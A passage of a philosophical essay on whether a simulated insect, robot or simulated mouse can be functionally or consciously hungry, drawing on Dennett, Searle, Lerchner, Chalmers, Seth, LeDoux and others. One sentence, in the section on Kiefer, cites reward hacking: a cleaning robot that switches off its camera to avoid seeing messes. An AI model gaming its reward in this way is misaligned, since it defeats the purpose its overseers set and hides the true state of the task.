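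"Hungry" lets us shorten the records of both bites and turns with a single list of times. Someone could also shorten the record of bites without mentioning hunger, by noting when long runs of biting begin and end, but the record of turns would then need its own list. Bennett makes this kind of unity a condition for using mental terms. We have reason to say that a sea creature wants food if it gets food in many different ways, in situations with nothing else in common. We don't need to say so if it simply brings its tentacles to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical.

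By Bennett's standard, a thermostat has no wants. The case for the label is only slightly stronger in the insect, because its hunger links just a few reactions to smell and touch. The case is much stronger in mice, because hunger also changes what they learn, how hard they work and what risks they take.

Dennett argues that a pattern which supports predictions like these is a causal power. This is his reply to a critic who might say that hunger is just a summary and that the neurons cause all the behaviour. A restaurant sign reading "Free Lunch" would draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and what it means to passers-by predicts the crowd better than the colour of its letters does. An experimenter could make the insect search for food either by draining its energy store or by holding down the reading of its energy sensor. "Hungry" describes what the two changes have in common.

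Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter test based on how hard it is to read the pattern off the physical system. By this test, a system instantiates a pattern well if a short program can compute the interpretation. This is close to Tomasik's idea of giving more weight to simpler interpretations, but Millhouse presents it as a more realist alternative to Dennett's account.

### When two descriptions predict equally well

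Dennett accepts that two real patterns can conflict. In his example, Brown and Jones each interpret the behavior of a woman, Ella. Both predict most of what she does, but they make mistakes on different occasions and may disagree even about a major decision. Each treats their own wrong predictions as noise. If both do well over the long run and neither can improve by borrowing from the other, Dennett thinks there may be no further fact about which of them has described her real beliefs.

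Such ties are sometimes temporary. Suppose Brown calls the insect hungry whenever its energy is below 80%, and Jones calls it hungry whenever it has just taken a bite. Brown wrongly expects it to stop eating at 80%. Jones fails to predict when a meal will start or end. They might make the same number of mistakes, but someone who considers both energy and recent biting will predict better than either of them, because each left out a factor that matters.

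It is harder to choose between calling the insect hungry and calling it thirsty, because even complete knowledge of the circuit rules out neither. Dennett finds the same problem in the thermostat. If someone connected it differently, it could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so little about the device itself makes its states about temperature.

Dennett's solution is to give the thermostat more to do. It could have an eye that recognises shivering people, store the fact that Winnipeg is cold in December, and buy its own fuel. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs it could do without internal changes. Likewise, if the insect needed both food and water, detected them differently and learned where to find each, only one of its drives could plausibly be hunger.

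McCarthy expects that two very different ascriptions will rarely fit equally well, and compares the search for a good one to solving a cryptogram. Nobody proves that the solution is unique, but people almost never find two unless the message is very short. Dennett likewise calls such ties negligible in practice when the subject is a person, though important in theory. The insect is more like a very short message. Two readings fit it equally well, which is a fact about the insect, and more experience with the same circuit won't change it.

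The predictive view is less useful for deciding whether a creature feels hungry. Dennett holds that having beliefs is just being reliably predictable from the intentional stance. Even someone who agrees about beliefs would need a further argument to say the same of feelings.

### Minds in triangles and wheels

The psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel (1944) showed students a short film of two triangles and a disc moving around a rectangle with an opening like a door. They asked 34 of the students to write down what happened. Only one described the film in purely geometrical terms. Nearly all the others described the shapes as people who fought, chased one another and escaped.

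The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg made a related point in *Vehicles* (1984) with imaginary machines that have two light sensors and two motor-driven wheels. Suppose a lamp to the left makes the left sensor read 0.8 and the right one 0.4. If each sensor drives the wheel on its own side, the left wheel turns faster and the vehicle swings right, away from the lamp. If each sensor drives the opposite wheel, the right wheel turns faster, and the vehicle swings towards the lamp and speeds up as it gets closer. An observer who doesn't know about the wiring might say that the first vehicle is afraid of lamps and the second wants to attack them.

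These cases are the best evidence for projection because the observers describe far more than is there. Watt (1998) argues in *Seeing things as people* that researchers who ignore this tendency can't separate their own psychology from that of the thing they study, and may find "ghosts in the network" that they put there themselves. Watt also reports that the more humanlike people judge something to be, the more thinking and experience they tend to attribute to it.

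The tendency may still have been worth acquiring. *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction* argues that people learn their everyday picture of the world by picking out real patterns in what they sense. If we learned to see hunger by watching people and animals that really were hungry, the tendency would be reliable in those cases. Films and wheeled machines could mislead us because they show a few of the same signs.

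### What people include in hunger

Surveys have measured which other capacities people associate with hunger. *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) used photographs and short descriptions of characters such as a frog, a robot, a man and God. Online, 2,399 people compared the characters in pairs, each on one of 18 mental capacities, such as which character was better able to feel hunger (Science News, *Two dimensions of mind perception*).

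The judgements fell into two groups. Hunger belonged to "experience", along with fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy. The other group, "agency", contained self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought. Macmillan's *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, a textbook figure of the results for 13 characters, shows that people judged normal adults to have both experience and agency, and a man in a persistent vegetative state to have some experience but very little agency.

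So people tended to attribute hunger to the same characters to which they attributed pain and consciousness. A researcher who labels a simulated network "hungry" may mean only that a state has certain causes and effects, but many readers will probably take the word to mean that the creature feels something.

Kara Weisman, Carol Dweck and Ellen Markman (2017) suspected that comparing such different characters had influenced the result, since two capacities can look alike simply because the same characters have both. They therefore asked each person about a single being. In their first study, half the participants saw a picture of a beetle and half saw a robot, and all of them answered 40 questions about what it could do or feel (Stanford News, *Stanford scholars probe how Americans think about mental life*). The researchers then looked for correlations among the answers. The research had 1,400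 participants, according to The Stanford Daily's *Psychologists explore how people conceive of human experience* (2017).

HRI Scale Database's *Rethinking People's Conception of Mental Life* (2025) reports three groups of items, called body, heart and mind. The body group includes getting hungry, pain, tiredness and being conscious, while guilt and pride belong to the heart. Hunger is thus no longer grouped with pride and embarrassment, but it is still grouped with pain and consciousness.

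The list of body items also includes "doing computations", probably because of an opposite pattern in which people who thought the being could compute tended to deny that it could get hungry. If so, the survey gives little support to the idea that people will see hunger in any machine. When asked to think about it, many people seem to treat hunger as needing a living body.

Language may make people more willing to attribute mental states. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming (2024) surveyed 300 US residents about ChatGPT, and a majority thought there was at least some possibility that it had conscious experience. More frequent users tended to attribute more experience to it. The study can't show whether using the chatbot changed their minds or whether people who already thought this way used it more. It also concerned experience in general, so it doesn't show that people would call a chatbot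 hungry.

### How to test for projection

None of these findings shows that a particular creature isn't hungry. People who see faces in clouds are still usually right when they see one on a person. Researchers could test how much a label depends on the observer by showing people films of a simulated creature and varying its appearance separately from its energy. The invented results below give the share of viewers who call the creature hungry.

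| Appearance | Energy store empty | Energy store full |
|---|---|---|
| Large eyes and a soft body | 90% | 80% |
| Plain grey box | 40% | 30% |

The creature's appearance changes the answers by 50 percentage points and its energy by only 10, so these viewers are mostly responding to the eyes. But if an empty creature really is hungry, 90% of viewers are right about the empty creature with eyes. If all four films are equally common, viewers say "hungry" for 65% of the empty creatures and 55% of the full ones. That answer therefore raises the chance that the creature is empty from 50% to 65/(65 + 55), or about 54%. The viewers' judgement is biased, but it is still weak evidence for hunger.

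A better check is to look at the creature instead of the viewers. In Heider and Simmel's film, a triangle seems to chase a disc, but it would follow the same path if someone erased the disc from every frame, because nothing in the film makes it respond to the disc. Removing the food from the simulated insect's world changes the insect's path, and filling its energy store stops its search. Braitenberg's vehicles would pass the removal test, since they respond to the lamp. But "afraid" should also mean that the vehicle learns to avoid places where it has met lamps, or gives up something it wants in order to stay away, and a vehicle with only two wires can't do either.

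Observers could also bet on what a creature will do next from its internal states alone, without seeing the creature. If those who use "hungry" win more often than those who know only where the food is, the word describes something about the creature. Researchers could make the bets harder by secretly changing the creature's energy, or by moving it to surroundings nobody has seen before.

Some philosophers would say that no such test can show that people are wrong about feelings. In *Artificial Consciousness and Artificial Ethics*, Torrance (2013) imagines a gardening robot that shows convincing signs of distress when its owner mistreats it. On what Torrance calls the social-relational view, whether the robot is conscious depends on the attitudes society comes to adopt, and there is no correct answer beyond those attitudes. Torrance defends the realist view that society could be mistaken,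 either by pitying a robot that feels nothing or by ignoring one that suffers.

Public opinion can't change what a neuron responds to, so the social-relational view is plausible only for felt hunger. The experiments described here don't settle whether Torrance or the opposing view is right about that feeling. They can show that viewers were responding to a creature's large eyes, or that its behaviour depends on its energy. But even if a creature passed every test of behaviour and mechanism, people could still be projecting the feeling onto it.

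## Can a creature be hungry if its food and body are simulated?

Every test described so far depends on the assumption that the creature has food and a body. But the food, mouth and energy store of Beer and Chiel's insect are only numbers in a computer's memory. Someone could accept all of Beer and Chiel's measurements, agree that nobody is projecting anything onto the insect, and still argue that it isn't hungry, because nothing in the computer needs food.

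### Storms, stomachs and furnaces

Searle raised this objection in 1980. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, recall his remark that nobody expects a simulated fire to burn down the neighbourhood or a simulated rainstorm to soak anyone. In a 1990 article, *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, Searle argued that running a program that models a brain doesn't produce a mind, just as running a program that models how a stomach digests pizza doesn't digest any pizza.

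This argument differs from the one about Searle's wall because here he can grant that the computer runs the right program and that the program describes the stomach correctly. The simulated stomach still doesn't digest anything, because digesting food means breaking it down, and the computer doesn't break any food down.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad applied the objection to artificial life in the early 1990s. He thought that a synthetic creature, built from physical parts, could really be alive even if its materials were unlike any animal's. But he thought that a virtual creature, which exists only in a program, is a set of symbols that people can systematically interpret as alive, and is no more alive than a virtual furnace is hot. In his view, biologists can still use a virtual creature to predict and explain real animals.

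The replies to the triviality argument don't answer Harnad's objection. He can agree that "hungry" fits the simulated insect without the contrived mapping that a rock or a clock would need, but he denies that this makes the insect alive.

Unlike a simulated storm or stomach, some simulations produce the real thing. A simulated adding machine really adds, and people who play chess on a simulated board really play chess. Hunger involves both kinds of process. Digesting food and burning fuel need real material, but a computer can really compare signals, keep arousal going and switch behaviour on and off, as the insect's circuit does.

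### Lerchner's mapmaker

Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, tries to turn the objection into a proof that no computation could produce experience. Lerchner works at Google DeepMind but presents the argument as a personal view. It has five steps:

1. A machine carries out a computation only under a rule, f, that matches its physical states to abstract ones. If the machine goes from p to p′ while the computation goes from A to A′, then f(p) = A and f(p′) = A′.
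2. The abstract states are concepts, and only a creature with experiences has concepts. People get the concept "red" by experiencing many red things and keeping what those experiences share.
3. The rule f therefore exists in the mind of such a creature, the "mapmaker", and not in the machine.
4. So consciousness has to exist before there can be any computation. The correct order is physics, consciousness, concepts, computation.
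5. Computation therefore can't produce consciousness.

In the simulated insect, p might be the voltages that store an energy reading of 0.30, and A the concept of being low on energy. Lerchner accepts that a transistor settles into stable voltages by itself, but argues that someone has to decide that a range of voltages counts as one symbol, such as 1. A change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is physically real but doesn't affect the computation, because the mapmaker has assigned both voltages to the same symbol.

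Lerchner then distinguishes instantiating a process, which means reproducing the physical process itself, from simulating it, which means manipulating physical tokens so that they track the relations between concepts. A graphics chip that simulates photosynthesis perfectly doesn't make any glucose. Similarly, a logic gate in a simulation of pain switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, not because anything hurts, and it would switch in the same way if the symbols referred to nothing.

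Lerchner holds that an observer chooses which computation a machine carries out, and that this observer must already be conscious. Lerchner concludes that no description could make a computation conscious. The first claim alone is much weaker, because it would allow the observer to be a robot and the machine to have experiences under one description.

### Objections and Lerchner's answers

According to PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026), at least five other manuscripts had cited the paper by late April 2026. In one of them, Alex Bogdan expresses "respectful skepticism about strong impossibility claims".

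One objection to the second step is that it makes experience part of the definition of a concept. A program that sorts photographs by colour finds something that red things have in common without experiencing red. Lerchner replies that the program has found only a statistical average, which becomes a concept only when a creature's experience of red anchors it. This reply repeats the definition without defending it. In any case, functional hunger doesn't require the insect to have a concept of hunger, and a mouse presumably doesn't need one either.

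If every division into symbols needs a mapmaker, someone might ask who divides up the mapmaker's own brain. Lerchner answers that the mapmaker is the whole organism, not a little decoder inside its head, and that its metabolism filters a continuous environment into separate states without anyone choosing them. But then a physical system can draw distinctions through its own workings. The insect's search command neuron also draws one, since it fires above a certain level of arousal and stays silent below it. Lerchner would have to explain why metabolism can do this on its own and a circuit can't.

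Other philosophers, including Gualtiero Piccinini, argue that computation is a property of certain physical mechanisms, however anyone interprets their states. Lerchner responds with the example of a device that steps through a fixed sequence of voltages, which could represent a melody, the same melody backwards or a stream of share prices. Bishop and Nasuto also argue that, even if computation is defined by mechanisms, an observer still has to choose the system's boundaries and decide which differences between its states matter. But devices that ignore their surroundings, like Lerchner's and the clock, are the easiest to reinterpret, and far fewer descriptions fit the insect.

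The most serious gap is between the fourth and fifth steps. Only living people write descriptions of metabolism, but the chemical process doesn't depend on those descriptions, so it can still keep things alive. Similarly, even if only a conscious person can describe a chip as computing, the chip's physical activity doesn't depend on that person, and functionalists can say that only the activity matters.

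The argument also implies that computation can't be what makes a brain conscious. Lerchner accepts this, and says that treating a nerve impulse as a symbol takes a mapmaker too. On this view, a brain is conscious because of its physical make-up, whether or not anyone describes it as a computer. But a chip's physical make-up doesn't depend on how anyone describes it either, so the need for a mapmaker gives no reason to treat brains and chips differently. Lerchner therefore has to rely on a further claim that experience comes from a particular kind of physical organisation, which metabolism has and a chip running a program lacks.

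Lerchner supports this further claim by saying that if running a program gave a chip experiences, the chip's material would have to make it capable of experience, whatever program it ran. But different programs cause different physical changes in a chip. A brain under anaesthetic is made of the same material as one that is awake but differs in its activity. The remark about the logic gate has a similar weakness, because channels in a mouse's nerve cells also open in response to voltages. Lerchner can reply that in the mouse the hurting is part of the physical process, but that assumes the difference between mice and chips that the argument was meant to prove.

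None of this threatens functional hunger, since Lerchner agrees that the voltages in a computer cause one another to change.

### Food for a simulated body

Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, reply that the storm comparison conflates several relations. One system simulates another if an observer interprets its states as standing for the other's. It duplicates the other if it also reproduces the relevant material. Kanai and Ma call the intermediate relation realization, where the system has the same causal organisation as the other, built from distinctions that affect its own behaviour. A simulated brain may realize the organisation on which a mind depends without duplicating the brain.

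They illustrate realization with a system that has two inner values, x and y, and an input u, each either 0 or 1. At every step, the new x is the old y. The new y is 1 if exactly one of the old x and u is 1, and otherwise 0. Only x is visible from outside. If x starts at 0, y starts at 1 and u stays at 0, then x takes the values 0, 1, 0, 1. If someone forces y to 1 at the second moment, x takes the values 0, 1, 1, 1 instead.

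A computer that keeps x and y in two registers and follows the same rule responds to this interference in the same way. A lookup table that lists the correct output for every possible history of inputs would behave identically from outside. But no part of an ordinary table plays the role of y, so the same interference can't be carried out on it. Kanai and Ma count the registers as realizing the system and the table as only matching its behaviour. By this standard, a film of the insect eating does not realize its feeding circuit, but the running simulation plausibly does, because the insect's arousal is a stored value on which its later behaviour depends.

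They make a similar point about water. Simulated water can make a simulated body float and can dissolve simulated salt, but it doesn't wet the computer. Whether it counts as water depends on whether we consider its effects on simulated things or on the computer. Likewise, a patch of simulated food does nothing for the computer or its owner, but it is food for the insect because, unlike a simulated wall, it refills the insect's energy store.

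In the simulation, the stored value for food causes the stored value for energy to rise, and nobody has to write down in advance when the insect will eat. A critic could say that the insect eats only in the way that Hamlet dies of poison, but the poison kills Hamlet because Shakespeare wrote that it did.

Kanai and Ma also prove that if consciousness depends only on this kind of organisation, any system that realizes it has the same conscious properties. They admit that the proof follows almost immediately from their definitions. It is useful because it shows that a critic has to name a feature that matters for consciousness and that the simulation lacks. Metabolism is an obvious candidate.

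### Replacing the neurons one at a time

Chalmers gave a more direct argument that organisation is enough for experience. Suppose surgeons replace a very hungry woman's brain cells, one by one, with silicon parts that respond to every input exactly as the old cells did. At the end her brain is all silicon, but she still says she is starving and heads for the kitchen.

If her feeling of hunger has gone, it either vanished when a single cell was replaced or faded gradually. It seems unlikely that replacing one cell out of billions could end the feeling. If it faded, there was a time when she felt only faintly hungry, yet sincerely said that she was starving and reasoned as clearly as ever. Chalmers finds this implausible too, and concludes that the feeling would stay.

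In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth collects several objections. Block argues that the story assumes its own conclusion, because if experience depends on the material, replacing the material would change the experience. The woman might not notice, because her experience could change without her experiencing the change. Godfrey-Smith doubts that silicon parts could work exactly like living cells, and any difference would weaken the reason to expect the same experience.

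The philosopher Rosa Cao gives the example of nitric oxide. This signalling molecule passes freely through cell membranes, so a replacement would have to detect it in an enormous number of places. Some nerve impulses also seem to serve partly as maintenance, protecting the cell that fires them from a build-up of damaging molecules. For hunger, the replacements would also have to respond to the hormones that signal the state of the body's energy reserves. These objections challenge the claim that anyone could build the parts, but they leave open what would happen if someone did. Seth, however, doubts that we can learn much from imagining something that may be physically impossible.

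The argument also does not cover a simulated creature, because the woman still has a stomach and eats real food. To extend it to a simulation, the surgeons would have to replace her gut, her blood and finally her food with programs that send the same signals to her silicon brain. Her brain would work as before, so a functionalist could say that her hunger remains. But she would now need only electricity, not food, and the signals would still indicate low blood sugar even though she had no blood.

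### Something to lose

That last stage of the story suggests that a hungry creature must also have something at stake. Seth (2026), in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, defends biological naturalism, the view that only living things can be conscious, though perhaps not all of them are. Some biological functions, such as digestion and metabolism, necessarily involve particular materials. A brain cell also differs from a computer part because it constantly works to keep itself intact. Seth considers consciousness more likely to be a property of life than of computation, but doesn't claim to have disproved the rival view, and allows that life need not be based on carbon.

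Seth's view is about experience, so it bears on felt hunger. Kiefer's related view, in *On the possibility of deep alignment* (2025), is that desire is harder to build than knowledge. Almost any physical trace can carry information for something able to decode it, but desire has to start movement from within. Kiefer compares living things to a fire, which draws in air and keeps itself going once someone lights it. The physical processes that sustain a living body also drive its behaviour. A digital computer, by contrast, suppresses small physical fluctuations so that each 1 stays a 1, and its program can move to another machine. On this view, the simulated insect could track its energy without wanting food.

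Kiefer takes reward hacking as a sign that simulated agents lack real motivation. For example, a cleaning robot that loses reward whenever it sees a mess might switch off its camera. But living animals can also pursue a signal when what it normally indicates is missing. The underfed mice drank more saccharin even though it gave them no calories, and nobody would conclude from this that they lacked desires.

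The simulated insect has something like a stake in eating, since the program removes it when its energy reaches zero. How much this matters depends on what the energy does before then. In a starving mouse, the fuel that is running out also powers the neurons that detect the shortage. The insect's neurons don't use its energy store. They work as well at 1% as at 100%, and walking uses no extra energy. Without the line of code that removes starved insects, this one could continue at zero forever. Agents in the simulation of altruistic feeding do use energy when they act, but their controllers don't run on it either.

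One could answer that the program's rules are the insect's laws of nature. A mouse didn't choose the laws that make it starve either, and if a vet keeps it from starving by feeding it through a tube, that doesn't show it was never hungry. This reply is fair for functional hunger, because an insect that doesn't eat stops existing within the simulation, so its search for food has a purpose.

The consequences of not eating are still unusually easy to undo in a simulation. *AIs are not people* (Belrose, 2026) argues that software can't be conscious, partly because people can copy, reset and rerun it, while living things have no backup. An experimenter could save a simulated insect's state, let the insect starve and then restore it. Being able to restore it makes its death less of a loss, but doesn't obviously affect whether it was hungry before it died, since people would still get hungry even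 if doctors could revive those who had starved.

A programmer could also make the insect maintain its own neural network, for example by having each connection lose 1% of its strength at every step unless the insect spent energy on repairs. After 100 steps without repairs, a connection would keep about 37% of its strength (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), and the insect would soon struggle to find food. Its hunger circuit would then help to preserve itself, as a mouse's does. In *Why and How Not to Build a Conscious Robot*, The Good Determinist (2026) doubts that the functions that keep a system going require biological material. But if hunger requires a body that really rebuilds itself out of what it eats, simulated repairs are not enough, for the same reason that simulated digestion is not.

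### An insect, a robot and a mouse

Three cases help separate these requirements. The first is Beer and Chiel's simulated insect. The second is a robot with the same network, whose energy sensor reads the charge of a real battery and whose search command neuron steers the robot to a charger. The third is an imaginary simulation of a whole mouse, including its cells, gut and food.

| | Simulated insect | Robot with the same network | Simulated mouse |
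|---|---|---|---|
| What runs down | A number that powers nothing | Charge that powers the motors and the controller | Numbers for fuel that the simulated cells use |
| What happens when it runs out | The program removes the insect | The robot stops until someone recharges it | The simulated cells fail |
| Items met on the common-sense list | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

The functionalist replies work well against the comparison between the simulated insect and a simulated storm, but they defend only as much functional hunger as the insect already had. That hunger is still limited because the insect lacks memory, learning and rival drives.

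Moving the network into a robot doesn't change the network. Floreano and Mondada's robot comes close to this case, since it had a real body but a simulated battery. If they had fitted a real battery that gave the same readings, the neuron v_h4 would have behaved the same way, but the robot could have run out of power. Someone who says only the robot with the real battery could be hungry must hold that hunger depends partly on facts outside the controller. That isn't absurd, because a fuel gauge connected to an empty tank differs from one connected to a test circuit, even if both needles point to zero. For Harnad, a physical connection of this kind is what could make a robot a candidate for real life.

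Searle and Lerchner are less persuaded by the robot. Searle answered a similar proposal in 1980 by saying that a camera only gives a program more symbols. Lerchner points out that sensors produce numbers and motors act on them, but the program itself only turns numbers into other numbers. Connecting a weather model to live instruments doesn't make it weather. Lerchner grants that sensors help fix what the symbols refer to. This strengthens the case for functional hunger, because the robot's reading refers to the charge in its battery, while the simulated insect's store could equally well represent a water tank.

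The robot also only weakly meets Seth and Kiefer's requirements. Its motors slow down as the battery drains, and the controller eventually stops. But the robot doesn't repair or rebuild itself, and it can start again after a week without power, whereas a mouse that has starved to death can't be revived.

The simulated mouse would learn where food was, take more risks when underfed and stay motivated after its AgRP neurons went quiet. It would be hungry under any functional definition that fits real mice, unless the definition requires real food. The simulation would leave out nothing at the level of cells, although Seth warns that a digital program may only approximate continuous or chaotic processes.

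Kanai and Ma allow for small errors. If experience changes by at most L times any change in organisation, and the organisation of the simulated mouse differs from that of the real one by d, then their experiences differ by at most L × d. With invented values of d = 0.01 and L = 2, the limit is 0.02. With L = 1,000, it is 10, which might be enough to cover the whole difference between feeling hungry and feeling nothing. Nobody knows the value of L, or whether such a limit exists.

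The simulated mouse would have almost everything people associate with hunger except real fuel to lose. If hunger depended mainly on having such fuel, the robot and even a robot vacuum cleaner would be better candidates for hunger than the mouse, which is hard to believe. Seth can avoid this ranking by requiring a living body, which none of them has. But then Seth's view conflicts with functionalism over whether the simulated mouse could feel hungry, and recording its neurons wouldn't settle the disagreement, because the recordings would be the same on either view.

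## Would a state that works like hunger be felt?

People who agree on a definition of functional hunger and that a simulated creature meets it can still disagree about whether the creature feels anything when its energy runs low.

### The question left over

Chalmers (1995), in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, separates the "easy" problems of consciousness from the "hard" one. The easy problems are to explain how a system does things such as telling stimuli apart, reporting its own states or controlling its behaviour. Solving them may take a century or two, but researchers know that a solution would describe a mechanism that does these things. The hard problem is to explain why doing them comes with experience.

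Chalmers compares this with genes. If someone accepts that DNA stores hereditary information and passes it on, but complains that nobody has explained why it is a gene, they have misunderstood the word. A gene is whatever does that job. Similarly, once we have traced how low energy raises the insect's arousal and how arousal starts a search, it makes no sense to ask why the insect is functionally hungry. But someone who asks why any of this should feel like something doesn't seem to have made the same mistake. The philosopher Joseph Levine called this the explanatory gap.

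More detail about a mechanism doesn't explain why a state would be felt. Chalmers discusses a proposal by Francis Crick and Christof Koch that consciousness depends on nerve cells in the cortex firing in rhythm, 35 to 75 times a second. The rhythm might explain how a brain combines an object's colour with its shape, but not why anyone experiences the result. A complete recording of the simulated insect's 78 neurons has the same limitation. Each activation helps explain other activations and the insect's movements, and recording the computer's voltages would only explain these in finer detail.

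Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the insect feels hungry. If they would expect the same recording whether or not it does, a million steps of data should leave their estimate at 10%. The recording can change that estimate only if they have a theory that links feeling to something in the recording, such as information spreading widely through the network. Support for that theory has to come from elsewhere, most obviously from people, who can say what they feel.

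The gap doesn't show that the insect feels nothing. Chalmers thinks experience arises from physical processes, and his argument about replacing neurons implies that a perfect functional copy of a hungry person would feel hungry too. But he treats the link between functional organisation and experience as an additional principle, which explaining the functions doesn't establish.

### LeDoux's case against the word

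The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux spent much of his career studying how rats learn that a harmless signal predicts something harmful. Researchers called this learning "fear conditioning" and traced it to the amygdala, a part of the brain. LeDoux (2022) recalls in *As soon as there was life, there was danger* that some of them used "fear" only for a bodily state that links a threat to a response, while others meant the conscious feeling. Most readers assumed it meant the feeling, and the amygdala became famous as the brain's "fear centre".

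LeDoux thinks the evidence from people contradicts that view. When experimenters show people threats too briefly for them to notice, the amygdala and the body respond, but the people report no fear. Some patients with a damaged amygdala still have emotional experiences. LeDoux concludes that a threat sets off two separate processes, one through the amygdala that controls the body's response and one through the cortex that helps produce the feeling. He therefore renamed the amygdala's circuits "defensive survival circuits" and wants to keep the word "fear" for the feeling.

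In *Rethinking the Emotional Brain*, LeDoux (2012) also counts the circuits that maintain energy and nutrition as survival circuits. By that rule, Beer and Chiel's insect has an energy survival circuit, but calling the insect "hungry" claims more than anyone has measured. LeDoux quotes the ethologist Niko Tinbergen, who wrote about 70 years earlier that hunger is "a phenomenon that can be known only by introspection", and that applying the word to another species is therefore a guess.

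McDermott complained about flattering names for programs that lacked the ability the name implied. LeDoux objects to names like "fear circuit" even if the circuit does everything researchers say it does. He points out that people believe fear is in the amygdala, though nobody thinks there is a hedgehog in the gene called hedgehog. When researchers found circuits that make flies freeze and compared them with mammals' "fear" circuits, they encouraged journalists to conclude that flies feel afraid.

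LeDoux also argues that to produce a feeling, a brain must represent its active survival circuit together with the situation, its own arousal, signals from the body and relevant memories, and then categorise the whole state. The simulated insect has the circuit and the arousal, but nothing in it represents them. A programmer could add a module that monitors arousal, remembers earlier shortages and attaches the label "hunger". The insect would then come closer to meeting LeDoux's conditions, but Chalmers's question would still apply. In a similar theory by the psychologist Bernard Baars, the contents of consciousness are those available to the whole system, and Chalmers asks why being available should make them felt.

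Findings about fear may not carry over to hunger, though *Conscious and unconscious processes in vision and homeostasis* describes a similar split in people. Only some of the body's responses to an energy deficit lead to felt hunger, and others, such as burning less energy, never become conscious. But *The Four Realms of Existence. A New Theory of Being Human* contrasts LeDoux's view with that of the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who counts hunger among the primordial feelings, which he thinks help animals regulate their bodies more efficiently. If Damasio is right, the feeling is part of the regulation, at least in animals with nervous systems.

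### Keeping the word without the feeling

Anderson and Adolphs (2014) accept LeDoux's distinction but draw the opposite conclusion about which words to use. Their paper, *A Framework for Studying Emotions Across Phylogeny*, defines an emotion as a central state of the nervous system that certain stimuli set off and that causes behaviour and bodily changes. In people it also causes feelings, but these are not part of the definition. They point out that scientists have learned a great deal about vision from animals without first explaining conscious sight, and think research on emotion can proceed in the same way.

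Researchers distinguish such states from reflexes by several properties. The states vary in strength, outlast whatever set them off, and can be positive or negative. They carry over into new situations and affect many responses at once. After being shaken vigorously, for example, honeybees responded more pessimistically to an ambiguous smell. Hunger in flies shows some of these properties, because it changes how their taste neurons respond and so makes the flies more sensitive to sugar.

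The simulated insect does fairly well on this list. Its arousal varies in strength, its feeding movements continue after someone removes the food, and the same arousal affects both searching and biting. But it has no opposing state, such as fear, and its arousal affects only feeding.

Researchers disagree about whether hunger is an emotion. Anderson and Adolphs mention that some call it a "homeostatic emotion", but Adolphs (2026), in *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression*, excludes it because, unlike fear of a predator, it is not about anything in the surroundings. He treats emotions as functional states and stresses that this doesn't imply that animals lack conscious experience. By the same reasoning, researchers can study hunger as a functional state, whether or not it is an emotion.

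In *Are LeDoux's survival circuits basic emotions under a different name?*, the philosopher Andrea Scarantino proposes reversing LeDoux's rule and using emotion words only for states that motivate behaviour, with or without feelings. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* objects that LeDoux treats what people say as the gold standard of evidence for emotion, which creates a problem for animals, human infants and adults who have lost their speech. Barrett (2019), by contrast, remarks that replacing "emotion" with "bodily control" in most of Adolphs and Anderson's sentences about the brain would not change their meaning. If so, the word "emotion" adds little to the science.

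Some researchers compromise by marking the word. *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions* lists several ways to do this, including adding "-like", as in "fear-like", putting quotation marks around "wanting", and using capital letters, as in SEEKING. The label "SU_Hungry" that Błądek and colleagues use for simulated creatures serves the same purpose.

Much of this dispute is about vocabulary, because LeDoux agrees with Anderson and Adolphs that finding a circuit does not show that an animal feels anything. LeDoux is right about the risk of misunderstanding, since people tend to group hunger with pain and consciousness. But if researchers adopted his solution and stopped saying that a starved mouse is hungry, many readers would probably conclude that it feels nothing, which the data don't show either.

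### What the insect might lack

On Chalmers's view, whether the insect feels hungry is a further fact that its functional hunger does not settle. To find out, we would need a principle for determining which physical systems have experiences. Frankish (2024) notes in *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism* that philosophers have proposed principles that limit experience to humans or to living things, and others that extend it to every particle. He argues that no experiment could confirm any of them, because researchers can observe only behaviour and the states of brains or machines.

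Another objection starts from the fact that people's remarks about their feelings have physical causes. Tomasik's Reducing Suffering essay on the hard problem quotes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who points out that if experience had no physical effects, Chalmers would have said the same things about it even if he had none. Chalmers, however, allows that experience may turn out to have an important role, and says that explaining the role still wouldn't explain the experience.

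If function alone determines whether a state is felt, the only question is which functions are enough. Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, takes this view in the organization's *A conversation with Brian Tomasik, October 6, 2016* (2016). He thinks a system is conscious only if it has certain features working together in the right way. A giant lookup table that gave the same answers as a person wouldn't qualify, however much computing it did. In the experiments with unnoticed threats, people's brains and bodies responded without any reported feeling, which suggests that responding to a need isn't enough either. On this view, the insect probably needs more than a feeding circuit to feel hunger, though nobody knows exactly what.

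Tomasik would question what those experiments show. In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, he says that we call a brain process unconscious when its information doesn't reach the parts of the brain responsible for thought, memory and speech. The nerves in a hand also process information, but they can't report it. So a missing report shows that the information didn't reach the parts of the brain that produce reports. Whether the process could still count as a feeling depends on how we define "feeling".

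### Illusionism and Tomasik's eliminativism

Illusionists say that the further fact only seems to exist. On Frankish's account, people really see, ache and get hungry, but these experiences have no private, indescribable quality beyond their effects. A stimulus changes attention, expectations, motivation and much else. The brain monitors these reactions with a simplified model, much as icons on a screen stand for complicated processes inside a computer. The model makes it seem that we are directly aware of a simple inner quality, and even people who reject this impression still have it.

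The simulated insect can't have this illusion, because it has no model of its own reactions. That doesn't rule out experience on Frankish's account, since he holds that consciousness consists of the reactions, not the monitoring of them. But the insect has so few reactions that the case for its experience is much weaker than it would be for a simulated mouse whose hunger affected its learning, attention and willingness to take risks.

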